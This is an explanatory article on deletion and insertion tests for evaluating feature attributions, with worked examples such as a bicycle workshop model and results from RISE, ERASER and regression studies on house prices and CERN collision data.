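# Deletion and insertion tests for feature attribution: what each test assumes and when it applies

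## What a feature attribution says

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that output. A doctor might use these numbers to see whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and researchers have proposed attribution methods for preparing the notices that give these reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

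Deletion and insertion tests check these lists. A deletion test removes the highly rated parts of the input and measures how far the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty or neutral input and restores the highly rated parts. Both are easy to run. They can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders even when neither test is faulty, and much of the reason is what people want the attribution to explain.

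Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles a workshop will finish in a day from the number of frames and the number of pairs of wheels in stock. Each of these two numbers is a *feature*, a unit of the input that a tester can change separately. A bicycle needs one frame and one pair of wheels, and the workshop never finishes more than ten a day, so the model predicts the smaller of the two numbers, up to a maximum of ten. Given 20 frames and 30 pairs of wheels, it predicts ten. This prediction is the *model score*, the single number that a tester reads from the model. A *feature attribution* assigns one number to the frames and another to the wheels. Most methods also need a *reference input*, often called a baseline in the literature, to supply the values of missing features. In this example, the reference input is an empty stockroom, for which the model predicts zero.

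The same terms apply to a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball and watched the output of an image classifier. The features are patches of the picture, the model score is the probability of "pomeranian", and the grey square supplies the reference values. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability dropped sharply. If the ball was still visible, the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball".

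### Four methods on one prediction

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes slightly. A large gradient at a pixel means that changing the pixel slightly would change the class score a lot.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, follow a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. The method averages a feature's gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

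IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model score, and α runs from 0 at the reference x′ to 1 at the input x. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

*Occlusion* is the grey-square method: replace one feature, leave everything else alone, and record the drop in the score.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. When features are added to the reference input one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular SHAP method on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

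On the workshop's prediction of ten bicycles, with the empty stockroom as the reference, the four methods give these numbers:

| Method | What it measures | Frames | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in today's stock | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Effect accumulated on the way up from an empty stockroom | 10 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Loss when one part alone runs out | 10 | 10 |
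| Shapley value | Average gain over both orders of delivery | 5 | 5 |

All of these calculations are correct. The gradients are zero because the workshop is already at its ceiling, so one more frame or one fewer changes nothing. Integrated gradients credit only the frames because frames are the scarcer part on the straight line from nothing to 20 frames and 30 pairs of wheels, and so they limit output until it reaches the ceiling. Occlusion gives each part the full ten because losing either one stops production, so its numbers add up to twice the prediction.

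A manager considering whether to order one more frame needs the gradient. One worried about a lost shipment of wheels needs occlusion, and would be badly misled by the zero from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a version of this example without the ceiling, in which integrated gradients again credit only the scarcer input and the Shapley value again splits the credit evenly. They write that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

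Attribution methods disagree in the same way on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Most models have no known true importances that could settle such disagreements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an input with d features has d unknown importances, but the model supplies only one prediction to determine them. Requiring the importances to sum to the prediction hardly helps. In the workshop example, (10, 0) and (5, 5) both sum to ten, and so do infinitely many other pairs.

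A second obstacle is that nobody can tell from the highlighted picture alone whether an odd attribution comes from the method or the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where integrated gradients highlighted some pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The method may have made a mistake, or the classifier may really use leaves to recognise this butterfly, in which case the attribution was right.

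The main exception is artificial data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) build images, tables and time series whose components they can remove cleanly, so that they can measure each component's effect on the model directly. For other data, researchers use indirect measures, of which there are many. The paper cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics.

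People can judge an attribution's *plausibility*, which is whether it looks right to them, as when an attribution for "dog" highlights the dog. Most uses depend instead on *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour on the input in question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and evaluate the two separately because conflating them does harm. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful attribution for that model highlights the snow, which a viewer may well take for an error. An attribution that highlighted the animal's face would look right to the viewer but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

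*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports this with experiments in a controlled setting where models could use a shortcut, a feature that lets them get the answer without learning the intended task. Training objectives that constrained the attributions gave the largest gains in plausibility, but a different objective did most to reduce reliance on the shortcut. Neither improvement implied the other. One controlled setting can't show how often plausibility and faithfulness differ in practice, but it is enough to rule out plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness.

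### Changing the input as a check

A tester can always change the input and run the model again. If a feature matters, changing it should change the score. Deletion and insertion tests use this idea, and their appeal is that they rely on the model's output instead of someone's expectations about the model.

The workshop shows how much the phrase "changing it" leaves open. Take away five frames and the prediction stays at ten. Take away fifteen and it falls to five. A tester who tried only the small change would conclude that frames do not matter, and would be right about small changes. So a perturbation can refute an attribution only if the attribution was a claim about that kind of perturbation. (There is also a practical worry, which Wang and colleagues raise: removing part of an input tends to damage the rest of it, and the score may fall because of the damage.)

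A fair test therefore has to start from the *explanatory target*, which is what the attribution is meant to explain. The target specifies the output, the comparison case, the claim about the features, and whether the attribution is about the model or the data.

An attribution must first specify which output it explains, because a model computes many numbers. One of the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus studied shows a car with text on it. The text produced the strongest response in one of the network's internal layers, but the final classification depended most on the wheel. Whether the text or the wheel should be rated higher therefore depends on which of those outputs is being explained. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all the methods it compares to explain the same number. Otherwise, a difference in what the methods explain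 would look like a difference in quality.

Changing the reference can reverse an attribution. Integrated gradients gave the frames ten and the wheels nothing when the reference was an empty stockroom. If the reference is instead a stockroom with 20 frames and no wheels, only the wheels differ from the actual stock, so the wheels get ten and the frames get nothing, even though the model and its prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input receives one half when the reference is (0, 0), but the second input receives everything when the reference is (1, 0).

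The claim about the features can be one of three kinds. The frames are *necessary* if the model stops predicting ten bicycles without them, which it does. They are *sufficient* if they would support the prediction on their own, which they would not, since 20 frames without wheels make no bicycles. The third kind is a numerical claim about how much a given change will move the score. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published measures of faithfulness, which correspond roughly to these three claims, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

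The last part is whether the attribution describes the model or the data. Suppose the workshop's table has a third column, the number of invoices for frames, which rises and falls with the number of frames. The model gives this column no weight, but the column is informative in the data, because someone who knew only the invoices could make a decent guess at the day's output. An attribution should therefore give the invoices zero if it describes the model and a nonzero value if it describes the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction between features that are responsible for the true label and features that influence the model's prediction. They choose to describe the model, even where it relies on spurious correlations.

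### Explaining by removing

Many attribution methods work by removing features, so they closely resemble the tests that evaluate them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods that do this and describes each by three choices.

- **Removal.** Most models cannot run on half an input, so a method needs a rule for turning the kept features, S, into a full prediction. Occlusion fills the gaps with a fixed value such as zero. The common version of SHAP fills them with values from other rows of the data and averages the resulting predictions.
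- **Model behaviour.** The method then needs a number u(S) to track as features come and go. It can be the prediction itself or the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true answer. A feature that raises a wrong prediction looks helpful on the first measure and harmful on the second.
- **Summary.** With d features there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, far too many to show anyone, so the method condenses them into one number per feature. Occlusion takes the feature out of the full set D and computes u(D) − u(D without i). The reverse procedure adds the feature to an empty set and computes u(i alone) − u(nothing). The Shapley value averages over all the stages between.

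Changing only the summary can change the attributions. Occlusion gave the frames ten and the wheels ten. The reverse procedure, which adds each part on its own, gives both zero because neither part makes a bicycle without the other. Covert and colleagues point out that the three choices are independent, so any combination yields a usable method. They implemented 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

These choices correspond fairly well to the explanatory target. The removal rule sets the comparison case and often determines whether the attribution describes the model or the data. The model behaviour is the output being explained, and the summary gives the claim about the features. Plain gradients and integrated gradients are not among the 26 methods, but both still need a specified output, and integrated gradients also need a reference input.

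Anyone who runs a deletion or insertion test must make the first two choices again, deciding what replaces a removed pixel and which number to record. Covert and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement on a classifier of handwritten digits. They built one attribution by replacing missing pixels with zeros and another by using a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the classifier's output from partial images. The zero-based attribution scored better on both deletion and insertion when the test also used zeros, but the surrogate-based attribution scored better when the test used the surrogate.

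## How deletion and insertion scores are calculated

Before running a deletion test, a tester chooses a model score and a *replacement rule*, which determines what replaces a removed feature. The test then has six steps.

1. Rank the features from highest attribution to lowest.
2. Record the model score for the original input.
3. Replace the highest-ranked feature, or the highest-ranked batch of features, and record the score again.
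4. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until only the reference input is left.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of features replaced and take the *area under the curve* (AUC). The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so this area is the curve's average height.
6. Repeat the procedure with the features in random order, preferably several times, and compare.

In a deletion test, a good ranking makes the score fall early, so a lower area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the original features in the same order, from the highest-ranked down. A good ranking then makes the score rise early, so a higher area is better.

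### A worked example

Take a model that adds up the contributions of four features, A, B, C and D, which are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. A removed feature counts as zero, so the original input scores 10 and the reference input scores 0. An attribution of 4, 3, 2 and 1 is exactly right for this model, and the tests give these curves:

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
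| Deletion, highest first | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Insertion, highest first | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Deletion, random order (expected) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deletion, lowest first | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6.25 |

Straight lines join the points, so each endpoint gets half weight in the average. The area for highest-first deletion is therefore (5 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.75. In a random order, each feature is equally likely to come at each step, so a step removes or adds 2.5 on average, and the expected area is 5 for both deletion and insertion. A single random order can give an area from 3.75 to 6.25, so it helps to average several.

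Even a perfect attribution scores 3.75 here, because deleting A still leaves 6 points that belong to the other features.

### Insertion is deletion backwards

The lowest-first deletion curve is the insertion curve read from right to left. For example, deleting D and C gives the same input as inserting A and B into an empty one. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that, with d features, inserting the top k gives the same input as removing the lowest d − k. Insertion in *most relevant first* (MoRF) order is therefore the same test as deletion in *least relevant first* (LeRF) order. This holds only if both tests use the same replacement rule and run to the end.

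Highest-first deletion and highest-first insertion, the usual pair, are different tests with no partial inputs in common. Between the endpoints, deletion runs the model on BCD, then CD, then D, while insertion runs it on A, then AB, then ABC. In an additive model this makes no difference. A adds 4 to the score whatever else is present, so the two areas always add up to the sum of the endpoint scores. If features interact, one area no longer determines the other.

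*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how finely its own attribution method divides an image and ran both tests on 1,000 photographs. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it scores the model on images close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. But this is true only of the early part of a deletion curve, because a test run to the end reaches the same black image.

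### From flipped pixels to RISE

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) used an early version of the test to check layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The classifier read handwritten digits, with white pixels coded as −1 and black pixels as 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its color. Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels first. In their illustrations, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time until the predicted digit changed.

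When Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest attributions, the score for the correct digit fell quickly. It fell much more slowly when they flipped pixels with attributions near zero. Flipping the highest-attribution pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. They warned that photographs would be harder, since a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, on the assumption that a region matters if destroying it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. They replaced the first 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. Their summary measure is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC):

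AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. In the four-feature example, the drops from the original score are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AOPC is 6. A higher AOPC is better.

Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods with random ordering on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. Gradients did worse than random ordering on one collection, whose photographs came from a different source than the classifier's training data. A follow-up paper, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), reported the area under the curve instead and confirmed that the classifier's score fell fastest when the pixels with the highest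 attribution scores were deleted first.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion as a pair in *RISE* to test the faithfulness of attributions. At the time, researchers usually checked whether an attribution fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

RISE's deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, which is zero in the published algorithm. Its insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels. RISE uses blurring for insertion because pasting an oval patch onto a plain background can make a classifier predict a balloon, and blurring makes such false shapes less likely. It does not use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained, so blurring does not really remove the content. Both tests replace N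 pixels per step until none are left, but the paper gives no value for N. Because the two tests use different replacements, deleting pixels from least to most important in RISE is not the reverse of its insertion test.

RISE is also the name of the attribution method the paper proposes. It runs the classifier on thousands of copies of a photograph with random parts darkened, and rates each pixel by the average score of the copies in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with a sliding grey-square method and two popular alternatives, LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, and Grad-CAM uses gradients in one of the network's later layers.

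| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

These figures are for one classifier, and the methods ranked in the same order on both tests with a second classifier. This agreement is encouraging, but RISE builds its attributions by darkening pixels, and the deletion test scores them by blacking out pixels. Covert and colleagues later found that such a match can favour a method.

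### What the area leaves out

The test uses the attributions only to rank the features. In the four-feature example, attributions of 400, 3, 2 and 1 give the same areas as the correct 4, 3, 2 and 1, although they make A look more than a hundred times as important as B. Shanklin and colleagues make this explicit by writing each area as a weighted average of scores on partial inputs that the ranking alone determines.

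Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled the values of one attribution map for a photograph of a bird without changing their order. The four resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had the same deletion and insertion areas.

As a complement, they proposed *deletion correlation*, the correlation between each feature's attribution and the drop in score when the test removes that feature. The correct attribution in the example has a correlation of 1, and the one with 400 has about 0.78. Correlation ignores overall scale, so 40, 30, 20 and 10 would also get 1. Among the methods that Gomez and colleagues applied to a standard bird classifier, RISE had the highest deletion correlation, 0.57, but a worse deletion area than Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. So a method can estimate the relative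 sizes of attributions better than another method but rank the features worse. The matching correlations for insertion were close to zero for every method, so the sizes carried almost no information about how much each restored region raised the score.

The area also doesn't show where on the curve the score changed. Suppose a second additive model has contributions of 1, 8, 1 and 0, and an attribution ranks the features in that order. The deletion curve is 10, 9, 1, 0, 0, and its average height is 3.75, the same as for the first model. That was the best possible result for the first model, but here the attribution puts the wrong feature first, and the correct order would have scored 2.

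Comparing areas across models or inputs is therefore risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses this by expressing each AOPC relative to a lower and an upper bound for that model and input. Trying every order is impossible for long inputs, so the paper estimates the bounds with a beam search, which builds orders step by step and keeps only the most promising few. The estimates stabilised once the search kept more than about five orders. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and searches for the ranking that optimises the area itself, including the combined score of insertion area minus deletion area.

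### Steps, stopping points and signs

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and replacing them one at a time would take as many runs of the model. Most testers replace pixels in batches, which changes the result. With two features per step, the deletion curve in the four-feature example becomes 10, 3, 0 and its area rises from 3.75 to 4. The test can also no longer detect ranking mistakes within a batch, so ranking B above A doesn't change the score. Two areas are comparable only if the testers used the same steps.

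Many testers also stop early. Gevaert and colleagues replace at most 15% of the pixels, partly because the images look less like real photographs as the test goes on. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removes 5% at a time and stops at 45%. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) runs RISE's tests alongside others that replace pixels in increasingly large groups, so that more measurements fall near the top of the ranking. A survey page by DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists the option of running the whole test but giving early changes more weight.

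Scoring only the early part of the curve makes sense if people will look only at the few highest-rated features. Highest-first insertion and lowest-first deletion are then no longer equivalent, because after 15% of the steps, insertion has restored 15% of the image, while deletion has left 85% of it intact.

The stopping point can affect AOPC. AOPC averages drops measured from the original score, so removing a pixel with no effect repeats the previous drop and does not shrink it. The average can therefore fall only if the model's score partly recovers. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) found that AOPC rose for the first 10 to 20 replacements and then dipped. The paper attributes the dip to unimportant pixels adding small drops that dilute the large early ones, but small further drops cannot lower an average of drops measured from the original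 score.

When some attributions are negative, features can be ranked by signed value or by absolute size, and the choice affects the score. Suppose feature D in the original example contributes −5 instead of 1, so that the input scores 4. Ranking by signed value gives the deletion curve 4, 0, −3, −5, 0, with an average height of −1.5. Ranking by absolute size removes D first and gives 4, 9, 5, 2, 0, with an average height of 4.5. Random ordering would average 2, so ranking by absolute size makes the attributions look worse than chance even though they are exactly right.

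DEEL, which publishes the Xplique software for running these tests, therefore tells users not to take absolute values first. Published descriptions are not always clear about this. Sarpong and Commey rank by attribution in their definition of deletion but by "attribution magnitude" in the caption of the accompanying figure. Ranking by absolute value is right if the attribution is meant to find the features that move the score most in either direction, but then the test should record only the size of the change.

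### Prices and other regression outputs

The plain area works well for image classifiers because the score usually starts high on the photograph and ends near zero on the blank image. A model that predicts house prices has no similar low value to end at. Adding 100 to every prediction in the four-feature example raises the deletion area to 103.75, compared with 105 for random ordering. Nearly all of that area comes from the endpoints, which don't depend on the ranking. The reference may also be another real house, perhaps one with the same predicted price as the house being explained.

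Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, solve this by measuring the area from a straight line between the two endpoints. Both of their tests start from an input x and swap in the features of a reference x′ one at a time. The insertion test begins with the swaps that should raise the prediction most, and the deletion test begins with those that should lower it most. With n features, and x⁽ʲ⁾ for the input after j swaps, the *area between the curves* (ABC) for insertion is:

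AUC = Σⱼ₌₀ⁿ f(x⁽ʲ⁾)

AUL = (n + 1)/2 × [f(x) + f(x′)]

ABC = AUC − AUL

AUL is the area under the straight line. AUC here is the sum of the scores, not their average. For deletion, Hama and colleagues subtract AUC from AUL instead of the reverse, so a high ABC is good in both tests. In the four-feature example, AUL is 25, the insertion scores add up to 30 and the deletion scores to 20, so both ABCs are 5. Adding 100 to every prediction leaves both ABCs unchanged.

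The measure also works when the endpoints are equal. For example, a model might price two flats at $200,000 each. Replacing the first flat's floor area with the second's adds $30,000 to the predicted price, and replacing its location subtracts $30,000. In thousands of dollars, the insertion curve is 200, 230, 200 and the deletion curve is 200, 170, 200. Each has an ABC of 30.

For an additive model, the expected ABC under random ordering is zero. Interactions shift it away from zero. In the bicycle workshop, with the empty stockroom as the reference, every order gives an ABC of −5 for insertion and 5 for deletion. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected insertion and deletion values always sum to zero.

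They tried the measure on house prices in Bangalore, using a neural network with 38 features, 36 of them binary. For each of 391 held-out houses they looked for reference houses that differed in at least 12 features. From the 20 most similar of these, they chose the one whose predicted price differed most. This kept the hybrid houses fairly realistic while leaving a large price difference to explain. The mean ABCs, in units of ten million rupees, were:

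| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.628 | 0.423 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 |

DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on the reference, tied with Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients on deletion. Kernel SHAP was ahead on insertion, though it is much slower than integrated gradients. (Even so, ordering features by Shapley value does not always give the best possible area when features interact.)

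Ordering features by gradient did worse than random ordering, probably because the gradient doesn't depend on the reference house, while the test swaps a dozen or more features outright.

The second experiment used data on electron collisions from CERN. A neural network used 16 features to predict the invariant mass of a pair of electrons, which physicists calculate from energy and momentum. Hama and colleagues tested 2,000 collisions with three kinds of reference. The ABCs are in GeV, a unit of energy, and the last column shows how closely Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion results agreed across collisions.

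| Reference | Kernel SHAP, insertion | Kernel SHAP, deletion | Random, insertion | Random, deletion | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar collision with a very different prediction | 18.5 | 16.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.82 |
| Collision chosen at random | 30.4 | 11.8 | 3.8 | −3.8 | −0.28 |
| Average of every feature | 23.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | −4.3 | 0.59 |

The model, data and attribution method are the same in every row, so changing the reference alone turned strong agreement between the two tests into mild disagreement. Part of the reason is that mass cannot be negative but can be very large, so a curve has more room to rise above the line than to fall below it. Some of the rise is also artificial. In one random pairing, the model gave such extreme predictions for hybrids of the two collisions that the insertion ABC exceeded 150 GeV, although no collision in the data had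 a mass above 110 GeV.

The choice of reference also changed the ranking of the methods. Input × gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, did far worse than integrated gradients with the first two kinds of reference. With the average reference, their insertion scores were nearly equal, at 21.6 for input × gradient and 21.5 for integrated gradients. This is probably because Hama and colleagues had rescaled every feature to an average of zero. Each feature's value was therefore its difference from the average, so input × gradient happened to use the same reference as the test.

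Hama and colleagues suggest adding the insertion and deletion ABCs to get a single score, because the expected total for a random ordering is then zero, even when features interact. For the randomly chosen collisions, that total would combine two results that tend to move in opposite directions.

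## Necessary features, sufficient features and predicted changes

Insertion and deletion tests check different claims, but adding their scores treats them as measurements of the same quality. Suppose a classifier labels a film review "negative", and an attribution gives its highest numbers to the words "dull" and "overlong". A reader could take this to mean that the words are necessary for the label, that they are sufficient for it, or that the numbers predict how far the classifier's score would move if the words changed.

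The words "dull" and "overlong" may be enough for a model to label a review negative without being necessary, if the rest of the review makes the same complaint. Deletion tests check whether the output depends on the features, and insertion tests check whether the features are enough to produce it. Neither test checks the sizes of the attribution scores, because both use only the ranking.

### Removing words and keeping words

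For text, the standard versions of the two checks come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. A selected set of words is a *rationale*, and it gets two scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the rationale, and m is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. If the review scores 0.9 for "negative", 0.3 without the two words and 0.8 with only the two words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because sufficiency, despite its name, measures how much the probability drops when the model sees only the rationale. Both scores can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its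 original prediction after the rationale was removed.

An attribution gives every word a number, so a tester needs a cut-off to turn it into a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged each score across these cut-offs. Averaged this way, comprehensiveness is a coarse deletion test that stops when half the words are removed, and sufficiency is a coarse insertion test that starts from an empty text.

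They used the averaged scores to compare gradients with attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that control how much it draws on each word. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, by small margins of 0.009 to 0.015. On six of the seven datasets, LIME beat both methods on both scores. So a clearly better ranking can score better on both measures, and the choice of claim matters most when the candidates are close.

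### Predicting the size of the change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. Their measure, *infidelity*, is the average squared error when the attributions predict changes in the score:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

The random perturbation I is the amount that the tester subtracts from each feature. The actual fall in the score is f(x) − f(x − I). The predicted fall is I·φ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. The attributions must therefore be rates per unit. In the bicycle workshop, an attribution of 10 for a stock of 20 frames becomes 0.5 per frame. Lower infidelity is better.

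The result depends on which perturbations the tester draws. The table gives the infidelity of the workshop's four attributions under three choices of perturbation. Where the perturbation affects only one part, it is equally likely to affect frames or wheels.

| Attribution (frames, wheels) | Lose a single unit of one part | Lose all of one part | Lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
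| Integrated gradients (10, 0) | 0.13 | 50 | 0 |
| Occlusion (10, 10) | 0.18 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value (5, 5) | 0.05 | 25 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this pattern. Gradients have the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion has the lowest for removing one whole feature at a time. If the only perturbation is to remove everything, any attribution with the right total is optimal, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value tie in the last column. The Shapley value is the unique optimum for a particular weighting of all the subsets a tester could remove. With two features, the attributions that are optimal under this weighting must add up to ten and fit the single removals as closely as that total allows.

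So we can't use infidelity to tell which of the four methods is best until we decide which perturbations matter. We can then calculate the best attribution directly, because minimising infidelity is a least-squares fit of score changes to perturbations.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. Their *faithfulness correlation* is:

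corr over S of ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

The tester picks a random set S of features, with a fixed size such as five. The tester replaces these features with reference values, records the fall in the score, and repeats this for many sets. The test then measures the correlation between the sets' total attributions and the falls in the score. A high correlation means that replacing sets with larger total attributions tends to cause larger falls.

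Faithfulness correlation is a much weaker check on attribution values than infidelity. In the additive model from the previous section, the four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1. Attributions of −1, −2, −3 and −4 have a faithfulness correlation of 1, although they imply that every feature lowers the score. Each attribution is 5 too low, and because every removed set has the same size, the error shifts all the totals equally, which doesn't affect the correlation. Infidelity for single removals would be 25, compared with 0 for the correct attributions.

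### A different winner on each test

Shanklin and colleagues use a four-feature model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. With all four features present, the model's score is 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

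The proof compares three attributions. Infidelity uses single removals, and the other two tests use each attribution's two highest-rated features as the rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
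| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but comes last on the other two tests. Its top two features score only 1 alone, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves features 3 and 4, which still score 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Feature 1 contributes a lot when the other three features are present, but almost nothing when only feature 2 is.

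The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score and dividing all its scores by 20 gives valid probabilities. However, Shanklin and colleagues chose the scores to produce the reversals, so the proof shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

### AND and OR

The reversals occur only when features interact, and the simplest interactions are AND and OR. With two features, an AND model scores 1 only if both are present, while an OR model scores 1 if at least one is present. The table compares them with an additive model in which each feature adds 0.5 to the score.

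| Model | Deletion curve | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

The order of the features makes no difference in any row. Every attribution for the AND model does well on deletion and badly on insertion, and every attribution for the OR model does the opposite. A tester who didn't compare these areas with those from a random ordering could easily credit the attribution with a result that comes from the model.

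Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a deletion test wrongly treats one feature of an OR as useless. Removing either feature first has no effect, because the other still supports the prediction. This objection is good if the attribution is supposed to list every feature the model uses, but it fails if the attribution should list only what the prediction cannot do without, since neither feature is necessary while the other is present.

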